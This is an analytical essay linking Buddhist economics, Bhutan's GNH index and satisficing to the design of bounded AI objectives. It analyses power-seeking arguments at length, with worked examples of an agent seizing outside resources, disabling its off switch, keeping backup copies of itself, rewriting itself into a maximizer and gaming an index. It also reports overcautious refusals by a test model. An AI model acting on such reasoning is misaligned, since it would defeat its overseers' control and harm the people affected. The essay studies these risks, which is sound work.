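Lim, in *Development of a Buddhist Welfare Function* (2023), supplies the equation that Mendis left out:

W(c) = 2αc − c².

Here c is consumption, W is welfare and α is the right amount of consumption. Welfare changes with consumption at the rate 2(α − c), so consuming slightly more raises welfare when c is below α and lowers it when c is above α. Welfare is zero at c = 0, which Lim associates with asceticism or extreme poverty. It reaches its maximum of α² at c = α and returns to zero at c = 2α, which represents hedonism. Lim does not say how to find α for a given person.

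With α = 5, the formula becomes W(c) = 10c − c². The table uses this formula to score both Lim's agent and an insatiable one that always prefers more.

| Units available | Lim's agent takes | Welfare | Insatiable agent takes | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 25 | 12 | −24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |

When 12 units are available, Lim's agent leaves seven of them alone. When only three are available, the two agents behave identically and use all three, a result Lim accepts. The peak therefore restrains the agent only when there are more than the five units it wants. Three of Lim's agents sharing 12 units would want 15 in total and would leave nothing for anyone else. Payutto's rule against harming others ought to apply here, but the formula includes only the agent's own consumption.

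Lim's agent is still a maximizer. It solves the same kind of problem as the insatiable agent in the same way, and it stops at 5 because 5 scores highest. Wiese concludes the same about his own models, writing that "maximization is not foreign to Buddhist thought". Wintrobe (2019), in *Adam Smith and the Buddha*, holds that economics and Buddhism give opposite answers to the same question about human happiness. Wiese and Wintrobe can both be right, because two agents can want opposite things and pursue them by the same method.

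In AI terms, these models give the agent a bounded objective, which peaks instead of rising endlessly. They do not make the optimization mild, since an agent may still put extreme effort into making sure it gets its 5 units.

Lim cites the parable of the lute, which sounds right only when its strings are neither too tight nor too loose, as evidence that well-being lies between poverty and wealth. But in the original discourse, the Buddha is speaking to a monk who has been straining at his practice. His advice is about how hard to try, so it is closer to mild optimization than Lim's formula is.

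### Does the peak protect the resource?

Lim argues that a moderate agent consumes sustainably. The argument assumes that 2α, the point where welfare returns to zero, equals the whole resource stock R, so the right amount to consume is half the stock. If the stock grows at a rate γ, it changes at the rate γR − R/2, so it increases only when γ is above one half, and a forest does not grow by half every year. At a growth rate of 5% a year, moderation only slows the depletion. The moderate agent halves the stock about every 18 months, and the insatiable one, which Lim assumes consumes at the rate R, about every nine.

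The assumption that the right amount is always half of what remains oddly implies that people need less when they have less. A household that needed 50 sacks of rice last year would need only 25 this year because its barn held half as much. Payutto ties the right amount to health and purpose, which do not depend on how much rice is in the barn.

Suppose instead that α stays at 5 and the stock grows by 5% a year. Consuming 5 units a year is sustainable if the stock is at least 5/0.05 = 100. An agent that starts with 120 can take its 5 units forever, but one that starts with 12 will run out in about two and a half years. Whether "enough" for the agent is sustainable depends on the size of the stock, which the welfare function does not include.

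Lim arrives at the same threshold, α/γ, in a more careful model. Here the agent looks ahead and discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, so a low ρ means a patient agent. When ρ is below γ, Lim derives the rule

c = α + (2γ − ρ)(R − α/γ).

With ρ = 2% and a stock of 80, the agent would like 5 units a year but takes 3.4 to protect the resource. The stock grows by 4, leaving a net gain of 0.6, and gradually returns to 100. Lim suggests that meditation could help by making people more patient.

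The rule fails when the stock is above 100. For a stock of 120, it prescribes taking 6.6 units, more than the right amount, so that the stock will shrink to 100. By Lim's own formula, the agent would do better to take 5 and let the rest grow.

The restraint comes from patience rather than from the peak. A standard textbook agent, whose utility is the logarithm of consumption, never has enough. Yet with the same patience and the same stock of 80, it would take only ρR, or 1.6 units a year, less than half as much as the moderate agent. Lim's insatiable agent strips the resource because it does not look ahead, whereas the textbook agent saves so that it can consume more later. Its consumption passes 5 units a year after about 38 years and keeps growing. The peak matters in the long run, when the moderate agent's stock settles at 100 and the textbook agent's grows without end.

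### Where a want comes from

Lim labels consumption below α as chanda and consumption above it as tanha. For Payutto, the amount consumed cannot determine which desire is behind it. A person may eat once a day out of pride in being tough, and Payutto considers that satisfaction close to gratified craving. Similarly, Smith and Jones might do identical research for identical pay but from different desires.

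A defender of Lim could appeal to the philosopher A. J. Bahm, who, according to Wiese, argued that tanha and chanda differ in degree rather than in kind. Wiese adds that not everyone sees chanda as positively as Payutto does. If Bahm is right, a wholesome desire could turn into craving by growing too strong, and Koh allows for something similar. But the strength of a desire is different from the amount consumed, since a starving person wants food intensely and may be eating very little.

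A formula can capture part of the distinction. Smith's objective rewards knowledge, and Jones's rewards pay. While their employer pays for sound results, they behave alike. If the employer began paying for any result without checking it, Jones would have a reason to invent some and Smith would not. The most useful thing a designer can take from Payutto is probably this focus on which quantity the agent values for its own sake. Changing the shape of the reward curve does not help with that choice. If Jones's desire for money had a peak, he would still fake results until he had earned enough.

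The rest is harder to formalize. Tanha involves a sense of self, which none of these models contains. Buddhists also believe that people can retrain their desires, while household theory usually takes preferences as given.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made an early attempt to bring such training into economics. According to Lim, Kolm's 1985 model has a utility-maximizing individual divide time among consumption, labour and meditation. In *Nobody at Home*, a review of Kolm's book on Buddhism, Elster calls Kolm a utilitarian, like most economists. According to Elster, Kolm argues that people can treat Buddhist doctrines about the nature of reality as ways of looking at things, and judge them only by how well they reduce suffering.

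In Wiese's last model, the agent again divides time between work, leisure and meditation, but meditation now increases contentment, which multiplies the enjoyment of everything else. Contentment finally affects behaviour, because the agent can produce more of it. With the strength of effect that Wiese's figures imply, a person who is moved by craving and places no value on meditation for its own sake spends eight hours a day on each activity. This person is still moved by craving and has only found another source of satisfaction. Elster mentions a belief, which he thinks is widespread in the West, that happiness tends to come as a by-product of seeking the truth and escapes people who seek truth in order to be happy. If contentment works in the same way, a maximizer can't produce it by scheduling meditation for that purpose.

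Wiese summarizes a different approach by the Thai economist Apichai Puntasen, who treats goods as inputs, like flour in a bakery, and results such as a well-nourished body and a peaceful mind as outputs. Consumers then choose goods for these outputs instead of craving the goods themselves. This approach is closer to Payutto's than a single curve is, because it separates what people want from what does them good. It also requires someone to judge the outputs. Wiese remarks that the resulting choices could be those of Buddhist consumers or, perhaps, of "a Buddhist benevolent dictator". An AI agent that overrode its users' cravings for the sake of their well-being would be acting like that dictator.

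## How an agent with a modest goal can still go to extremes

The moderate agents in Buddhist economics stop taking more once they have enough, but the equations assume that they can take whatever amount they want. Real tasks can fail, so an agent that has no use for extra units may still want to be more certain of success, and it can nearly always increase that certainty a little further.

### The last fraction of a per cent

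Suppose an agent runs a workshop that has to produce at least 100 units this month. Meeting the target is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so a 101st unit adds nothing. The agent can choose from three plans.

| Plan | Chance of success | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| Adding spare capacity | 0.9999 | 100 |
| Seizing outside resources | 0.999999 | 1 |

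Because success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of each plan equals its chance of success. A maximizer therefore seizes the outside resources, even though this gains only 0.000099 over the plan that uses spare capacity. The objective gives no weight to the owners of those resources, so any gain is enough. An objective that peaks at exactly 100 units, like Lim's welfare function, would also give the agent a reason to make certain that it had not made more than 100.

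A satisficer that requires only a 0.95 chance of success accepts all three plans, and its aspiration level does not determine which one it carries out. It might take the first plan it finds, the quickest, or one at random. Raising the level to 0.995 rules out ordinary means, and at 0.99999 only seizure qualifies. A designer who insisted on near-certainty out of caution would therefore leave the agent no acceptable plan except seizure.

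A bounded goal does make an agent less willing to gamble. Suppose an attempt to seize outside resources might fail, and the workshop would then miss its target. The maximizer would make the attempt only if the chance of failure were below about one in 10,000. An agent that valued every unit equally, and could make a million of them with the outside resources, would try even with a 99.9% chance of failure, because a 0.1% chance of a million units is worth 1,000 units on average, while ordinary means yield about 100.

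Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion about expected-utility maximizers in general. Most of them will have reason to seek near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. The workshop agent's prospects are already very good. But a highly capable agent might find a way to seize resources that almost never fails, and its bounded goal would not stop it from using that method.

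### Checking without end

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a version of his best-known argument about modest goals, in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made ten, it still can't be completely sure, since it may have miscounted or have a faulty memory. Another check would make it slightly more certain, and the agent gains nothing by stopping, so it keeps checking. Better checks need better instruments and more computers, and the agent ends up turning most available resources into infrastructure.

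The argument assumes that checking never lowers the agent's expected score. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection raises its expected score by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If each inspection also lowers the score by 0.0005, the agent inspects twice and stops. Even a tiny penalty would eventually end the checking, though the agent might inspect many times first.

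A deadline also helps once it has passed. If the workshop needs 100 units by Friday, the agent has no reason to recount them on Saturday, because a recount can't change whether the workshop had them in time. Before Friday the agent can still have a reason to recount, and if it is in a hurry, it may prefer seizing what it needs to using slower methods. A monthly quota gives the agent a reason not to provoke people who could disrupt next month's production, but also a reason to make sure beforehand that they can't disrupt it.

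### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer

Since maximizing causes these problems, a designer might try a satisficer instead. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would be about as dangerous as a maximizer. His satisficer has a target for its expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it meets that target once it is 90% sure of having made ten.

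Let U be the satisficer's utility function and E the expected value. A maximizer of U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes does not. Therefore

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily edit its own code. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers.

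A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

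Other commenters pointed out that Sally could reach the same result by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. But one commenter noted that when several strategies reach the target, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule. In the workshop, ordinary means already give a 0.99 chance, above the target of 0.95, so the agent doesn't need to change itself.

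The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong. His argument shows that a satisficer may be willing to become a maximizer, and that it sometimes has to when its target is hard to reach. That willingness is still dangerous, because the satisficing rule allows the change. The agent could also build a separate maximizer without changing its own code, and that maximizer might keep running long after the satisficer's target was met.

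One of two repairs to the definition discussed under the post would require the satisficer to keep its expected utility above the target. Armstrong answered that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because without new information its expectation would never fall.

The other repair caps the value of each outcome before taking the average, rather than capping the average itself. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected yield is ten, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. With a cap of nine paperclips on each outcome, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the agent rejects it. This is more sensible, but Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded objective, like the one that seized the outside resources.

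### Why other decision rules also favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make a more general claim that applies even if an agent does not rewrite itself or build another. They argue that a tendency to gain power comes from "retargetability", meaning that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Many decision rules besides maximizing have this property.

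Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. The table groups these assignments by the utility of death and gives the chance of survival for three kinds of agent. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

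| Utility of death | Maximizer | Satisficer | Agent that picks the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six assignments. For the satisficer, two assignments favour survival, four make survival and death equally likely, and none favours death. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including quantilizers that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of all options. If survival leads to n times as many outcomes as death, at least n times as many assignments favour survival as favour death. Turner and Tadepalli count survival as a form of power because it keeps more options open.

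The agent tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, not because it has any drive to survive. An agent that ignored utilities and chose an outcome at random would also survive two times out of three.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this style of reasoning. He is criticizing an earlier theorem about maximizers by Turner and others, but he expects many of his points to apply to its successors. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but that does not mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways of assigning values that favour crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that reasonably good training likewise does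 not assign values at random.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to retire dangerous agents. But if a sophisticated agent would see little difference between those states, counting them is also a poor way to predict how it would treat shutdown.

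These are good reasons not to use the theorem to predict what a particular AI system will do, but it still counts against the hope that satisficing alone removes the incentive, whatever the goal. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They add that the results are not concerning if the AI's goals match human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable. For example, an agent that always takes the same action is not retargetable, but it is also not very useful.

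Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. An answer in conversation is weaker evidence than how a model acts when it controls real resources, but it shows that a model given one goal can take other goals into account.

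A bounded goal makes Thorstad's point stronger. If the workshop agent counted seizure as a loss of even 0.0001, it would use spare capacity instead. Because the task is never worth more than 1, no degree of success could make up for a loss of 2, whereas with an unbounded goal, enough extra output could outweigh any fixed loss. But bounding the goal does not add the loss to the objective, so someone still has to put it there.

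### Resilience as an instruction to an AI

Which power is most useful to an agent depends on how easily its goal is met. Tarsney contrasts an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly ideal, with a "hard to please" one, which finds most nearly worthless. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

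| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes are good enough | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one of the four is good enough | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent does better in the first position and the hard-to-please agent in the second. An agent that aims for "enough" is often easy to please, so it has most reason to seek power that protects it against a few bad outcomes.

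SEP's resilience principle recommends this kind of protection. UNDP says resilience implies a foundation of self-reliance, as well as self-discipline. For a farm family, this means a full pond and some stored rice. These reserves are small, and hardly anyone would object to the family depending less on lenders and distant markets.

An AI agent could follow the same advice by stockpiling money and computing power and keeping backup copies of itself. Self-reliance would mean depending less on its operators, who control it partly through that dependence. An operator who pauses the agent disrupts its task, just as a drought disrupts a farm. If such pauses cause half the workshop's failures when the agent uses ordinary means, disabling the off switch would raise the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.995, even though the agent wants no more than its 100 units.

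Tarsney gives a general reason to expect this. If a surviving agent could get the same prospects as a dead one by doing nothing, survival gives it every option that death would, and more. An expected-utility maximizer can therefore never do worse by surviving. The medical sense of the Thai word for resilience is unhelpful here, because an immune system resists things from outside the body, and an AI's corrections come from outside the AI.

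The rest of SEP would count against such behaviour. Moderation forbids gains at other people's expense, and a self-disciplined agent would presumably not hoard. But SEP does not specify whether an operator's command counts as a shock. An AI agent would need this defined, even though a person can usually tell help from interference without a definition.

A designer could keep the principle but apply it to the people the agent serves. The goal "Make sure the village has enough water for a 181-day dry season" gives the reserve a purpose and a size, and it does not require the agent to survive. Resilient villagers should also be able to manage without the agent. On this reading, an agent that made itself impossible to switch off would be failing at its task. SEP does not distinguish between protecting oneself and protecting the people one serves, probably because it was written for people, who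 may reasonably protect themselves.

### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, a method from decision theory, is a formal relative of the resilience principle. It means choosing the plan that reaches the required level under the widest range of conditions. The method doesn't need probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows how likely a shock is.

Suppose the workshop may lose some share h of its supplies, and that its output falls in proportion. A plan that normally produces y units then produces y(1 − h), and it still meets the target of 100 as long as h is no more than 1 − 100/y. With invented outputs for the three plans, the results are:

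| Plan | Normal output | Largest loss of supplies it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | 110 | 9% |
| Adding spare capacity | 150 | 33% |
| Seizing outside resources | 1,000 | 90% |

A robust satisficer seizes the outside resources. It needs only 100 units, but it maximizes its margin of safety. This even gives it a reason to plan for ten times the output it needs.

The designer could fix this by bounding the margin as well, requiring the workshop to withstand a 25% loss of supplies and giving no credit for more. Spare capacity and seizure would both meet this requirement, but a further rule to use the smallest sufficient means would select spare capacity. The New Theory farm's pond is similarly bounded, since it is a reserve against a dry season of known length. The designer has to accept in advance that the workshop would not withstand a 40% loss.

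### What it costs to limit the means

The simplest limit is a cap. If the designer forbids the agent to use anything from outside the workshop, the maximizer settles for spare capacity, and the ban causes 99 extra failures per million attempts. That is a small loss in this example, but a cap does the most harm in an emergency, when a larger reserve would have been useful. Caps also leave loopholes. An agent that may not store more than a month's materials could pay a supplier to store them, or build a second agent that the cap does not cover.

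A charge for resources is more flexible. Let p be a plan's chance of success, r the resources it uses and λ the charge per unit of resources. The agent then maximizes

score = p − λr.

Suppose ordinary means use 1 unit of resources, adding spare capacity brings the total to 2, and seizing resources brings it to 100. Doing nothing scores zero.

| Charge per unit (λ) | What the maximizer does |
|---|---|
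| Below about 0.000001 | Seizes outside resources |
| From there to 0.0099 | Adds spare capacity |
| 0.0099 to 0.99 | Uses ordinary means |
| Above 0.99 | Nothing |

The range of charges that lead the agent to use spare capacity is wide, so the designer doesn't need to be very precise. But that range depends on the value of the task. With a charge of 0.001 the agent uses spare capacity, but it goes back to seizing resources if the designer raises the value of success from 1 to 1,000 without raising the charge. The charge also covers only what the designer measures. It doesn't apply to electricity that bypasses the meter, so it could encourage theft.

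A penalty can also apply to power itself. Turner discussed one such method, attainable utility preservation, on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. It penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve goals other than its own. This would discourage seizing a warehouse even if the agent never used the contents. It would also discourage some useful preparations, such as filling a reservoir, because they change what the agent could do later. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

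Limits on effort restrict how long the agent may plan or how many options it may examine, so it may never consider seizing anything. Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge illustrates how such limits can also make an agent less useful. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its reward cannot get it any further. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can find its way through the level, which makes it both more useful and more retargetable. An agent that plans less also has less time to notice harmful side effects.

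A limit on effort can make Armstrong's problem worse. An agent that must limit its effort would have a further reason to build or become a maximizer, because that might take much less effort than doing the task itself. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the effort of any successor or helper the agent creates.

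## Setting, combining and revising thresholds

Levels for health, income or a safe climate are harder to state than the workshop agent's target of 100 units. An agent that serves people would usually need several such levels, along with a rule for what to do when it can't meet them all. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index is one of the most detailed attempts to set and combine such levels for people.

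### How Bhutan puts a number on enough

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced the idea of GNH in the 1970s, arguing that development should aim at well-being and not only at money. In 2005 the government decided to measure it with indicators. The first index, from 2008, had 72 indicators, each with a cut-off for sufficiency. People counted as happy only if they reached all 72 cut-offs, and nobody did.

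Since 2010, the GNH Index has had 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, living standards, culture and time use. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* (Ura, 2012) reports that some cut-offs follow international standards, such as those for working hours, while the income cut-off is based on one and a half times the national poverty line. Positive emotions had no standard, so the researchers made a value judgement and discussed it with officials and villagers. The consultations showed that no single set of cut-offs would suit everyone in Bhutan. The researchers also built 13 trial indices, with between 15 and 173 indicators, to see how much the choice mattered.

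Even the income cut-off involves some judgement. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) reports that the formula gave 13,857 ngultrum per person per year in 2010, which the researchers rounded up to 15,000, an increase of 8%. By 2022 the cut-off had reached 32,951 ngultrum, mostly because of inflation.

Achievement above a cut-off does not count. Ura gives the example of a perpetual student with 30 years of education. If the cut-off were 21 years (it is actually six), the index would treat the student as having 21. The cut-offs also work in only one direction. Someone who works eight hours a day or less passes the test for work, as does someone who can't find a job, and no income is too high to pass the test for income. The index therefore has no equivalent of the downturn in Lim's welfare function, where taking too much makes a person worse off.

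Each domain carries a ninth of the total weight. Outside the domain of psychological well-being, questions of opinion get a tenth of their domain's weight, partly because people's answers may shift as roads, electricity and schooling change what they compare their lives with. A person counts as happy with a weighted score of at least 66%, or about six of the nine domains. Ura gives three reasons for not requiring 100%: some indicators don't matter to some people (an atheist may not pray), survey answers contain errors, and people should be free to flourish in their own way.

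The share of people counted as happy depends heavily on the 66% cut-off. In 2022, 48.1% of Bhutanese reached it. Based on the same answers, 93.6% would have counted as happy with a cut-off of 50%, and only 9.5% with a cut-off of 77%. Asia News Network (2023) wrote that 93.6% of Bhutanese "report feeling happy", but nearly half of those people fall short of the official cut-off. Ura explains that a 50% cut-off would have left only about a tenth of the population for policy to focus on in 2010. The researchers therefore chose the cut-off partly based on how the government would use it.

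### One person's score

Pema, an invented farmer, reaches most of the cut-offs. The table lists only the ones she misses, on the assumption that she automatically passes the indicator for urban problems.

| Domain | Where Pema falls short | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | She is often worried or afraid | 0.83 |
| Health | She had 24 healthy days last month and needs 26 | 0.70 |
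| Time use | She works nine hours a day | 0.50 |
| Education | She cannot read, never went to school and scores low on knowledge | 0.20 |
| Culture | She thinks traditional etiquette is weakening | 0.80 |
| Governance | The nearest clinic is two hours' walk away | 0.60 |
| Community | She gives away less than a tenth of her household's income | 0.70 |
| Ecology | Wild boar damage her crops | 0.60 |
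| Living standards | Her income is below the cut-off | 0.67 |

The scores add up to 5.6 out of 9, or 62.2%, so Pema is "narrowly happy", which does not count as happy. Raising her income above the cut-off would bring her to 65.9%, which is still not enough. A fence that kept the boar out would bring her to 66.7%, which is enough.

The national index combines such scores with a formula that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty. Let H be the share of people who count as happy and A the average score of everyone else. Then

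GNH = H + (1 − H) × A.

In 2022, H was 0.481 and A was 0.579, which gives a GNH Index of 0.781. The shares in the next table come from the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy (77% or more) | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Extensively happy (66% to 76%) | 32.6% | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy (50% to 65%) | 48.7% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
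| Unhappy (below 50%) | 10.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GNH index | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 |

### What an agent would do with the index

The formula treats everyone who counts as happy as if they had reached all 33 cut-offs. Pema counts as 0.622 of a happy person before the fence and as 1 afterwards. The fence raises her score by 4.4 percentage points but her contribution to the index by 37.8. For someone with a score of 40%, the same fence would raise the contribution by 4.4.

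An agent tasked with raising the index would therefore look for people like Pema. In the 2022 figures, the narrowly happy score 59.7% on average, so they need about six more points to reach 66%. If all of them did, the index would rise from 0.781 to 0.965. Bringing all the unhappy people up from their average of 45.2% to 59.7% would take more than twice as large an improvement per person, but the index would rise only to 0.790. Each point of improvement raises the index more than six times as much when it goes to people near the threshold.

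The agent could also take from people well above the line. Someone with a score of 80% could lose three things each worth as much as Pema's fence and still count as fully happy. If the agent moved a clinic from a village of such people to Pema's, only the gain would show in the index. Within an indicator, too, a change can go uncounted if it doesn't cross the cut-off. An extra 1,000 ngultrum a year lifts a person with 32,000 over the income cut-off, but an extra 20,000 makes no difference to the score of someone with 10,000.

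The index leaves a third of the conditions open so that people can flourish in their own way. A maximizing agent would choose for them which conditions to leave out, probably the ones most expensive to provide.

Ura writes that guiding policy requires more detailed studies alongside the index. Human officials can use the breakdown by district or income to see who is missing out. But Ura also expects the index to give ministries an incentive to deliver services, and that incentive has the same bias.

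A designer could remove the jump by dividing each score by 66% and capping the result at 1. Pema's result would then rise from 0.94 before the fence to 1 after it, a gain of about 0.06. Someone at 40% would gain 0.07 from the same fence, so the agent would have no reason to favour people near the line. But the agent would still ignore losses above the line, and it would still be maximizing.

The index also lets gains in one area offset losses in another. It rose between 2015 and 2022 mainly because of improvements in housing, income, schooling, services and literacy, according to the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023). Mental health, healthy days, and cultural and political participation got worse over the same period.

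### The Doughnut

As O'Neill and colleagues define satisficing, meeting one threshold cannot make up for missing another. Their guide is the Doughnut, a ring whose inner edge covers needs such as health, education and energy, and whose outer edge covers pressures such as climate change and water use.

Their argument rests partly on the economy around AI. They think that an AI developed in an economy aimed at endless growth would learn to pursue growth as a goal, and that a superintelligent one might harm humanity in doing so. They think an economy that aimed at enough for everyone would give it a safer goal. They don't show how a growth-oriented economy would shape a particular model's objective, and a company that wants to grow could still train an agent to do a bounded task.

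They also sketch a future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. An index like Bhutan's could give this future a good overall score. It still fails under the Doughnut, because gains in areas such as education can't offset harm to the climate.

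The world today also misses the thresholds. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. An agent that accepted only plans that meet every threshold would have to reject all its options this year, including doing nothing. It needs a way to choose among plans that all fall short. Suppose one plan cuts emissions faster and another brings electricity to more homes. If the thresholds are not substitutable, the agent can't add up the gains and losses, but O'Neill and colleagues give it no other way to compare the two plans.

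Deciding how certain the agent should be of staying inside the ring also gets harder as thresholds are added. If a plan has a 99% chance of respecting each of the nine planetary boundaries, and these chances are independent, its chance of respecting all nine is only 91%. To be 99% sure of all nine, the agent would need to be about 99.9% sure of each. As in the workshop, the plans that offer such certainty may be the most extreme ones.

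The planet's carbon limit also does not determine how much a single delivery company's agent may emit. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing is more than stopping once the minimum levels are met, but they do not specify what else the agent should do or what would count as taking an objective to the extreme.

These gaps matter less for the kind of AI they prefer. They favour tools that help people solve specific problems over agents that act by themselves, and they want communities to decide together what is enough. A tool could show which thresholds a policy would break and leave the decision to a citizens' assembly, so it wouldn't need its own decision rule.

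### When no option reaches every level

The German economist Reinhard Selten, who began working on the subject with Heinz Sauermann in the early 1960s, proposed a rule for such conflicts. In his theory of aspiration adaptation, a decision-maker has a level for each of several goals, does not convert them into a common currency, and moves one level at a time. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, turn the theory into rules for software that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions:

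1. If an option meets every level and leaves room for improvement, raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step.
2. If an option meets every level but leaves no such room, keep the levels as they are.
3. If no option meets every level, lower the level of one goal, chosen in advance, by one step.
4. If every option falls below a fixed minimum on some goal, refuse them all.

The fixed minimums are mostly an addition by Hegelich and colleagues, who build them from several sources, including Selten's own discussion of risk.

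One of their examples concerns a server that an attacker may have compromised. The operators could install an emergency fix, which scores 4 for speed and 1 for security, or isolate the server first, which scores 2 for speed and 4 for security. Suppose the minimum acceptable score for both goals starts at 3, so neither option is acceptable. Lowering the minimum for speed to 2 makes isolating the server acceptable. Lowering the minimum for security instead, first to 2 and then to 1, makes the emergency fix acceptable. The same starting levels can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending entirely on the instruction about which goal to relax. The New Theory farm's advice to plant less rice in a drought is an instruction of this kind.

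An AI model can't reliably work out such an instruction from past decisions. Hegelich and colleagues prove that if the priorities behind those decisions varied and the model can't see them, the best it can learn is an average. If half the training examples put speed first and half put security first, the model will give each option a probability of 50%. If 70% put speed first, it will always choose speed, even for an operator who cares more about security.

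The fourth rule deals with a different problem, which is that many models of this kind must choose one of the options they receive. If the only options are deleting a live database and cracking the administrator's password, such a model picks one. Hegelich and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Evercursion, built a small model called Bartleby-1.2, after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who would "prefer not to". It refused all 80 sets of unacceptable options in one test. A simpler model with a "none of these" option and no aspiration rules did the same, so the refusals in that test did not depend on the aspiration rules.

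They helped more when the priorities changed. In 48 pairs of security cases that differed only in the operator's priorities, Bartleby-1.2 got 47 right, compared with 35 for a model given the priorities in its prompt. When the minimum levels changed, Bartleby-1.2 got 24 of 48 pairs right and the prompted model got 12. On a separate set of 200 cases, the prompted model did slightly better, with 171 correct answers to Bartleby-1.2's 163. Bartleby-1.2 was also overcautious, refusing in 29% of cases that had a safe option, compared with 12.5% for the simpler model.

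### Learning when to stop looking

Selten's rules assume that the agent knows how good its options are, but often it has to find out by trying them. Computer scientists study this with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which each machine (or "arm") pays out with an unknown probability. A maximizer tries to find the machine that pays out most often, while a satisficer looks for one that pays out often enough.

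Takahashi and others at Tokyo Denki University have developed a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the formula. Each machine gets the value

I = (n/N) × (r − S),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the machine, N is the total number of tries, r is the machine's average payout so far and S is the level that counts as good enough. The agent always picks the machine with the highest I.

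Suppose the agent has tried machine A 80 times, with an average payout of 0.5, and machine B 20 times, with an average of 0.6.

| Level S | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | A |
| 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.01 | B |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | −0.06 | B, for now |

At a level of 0.3, both machines are good enough, and the agent stays with the one it knows better even though the other seems to pay more. This is satisficing in Simon's sense. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) describes the rule this way: the agent stops exploring once it finds an action that exceeds the level.

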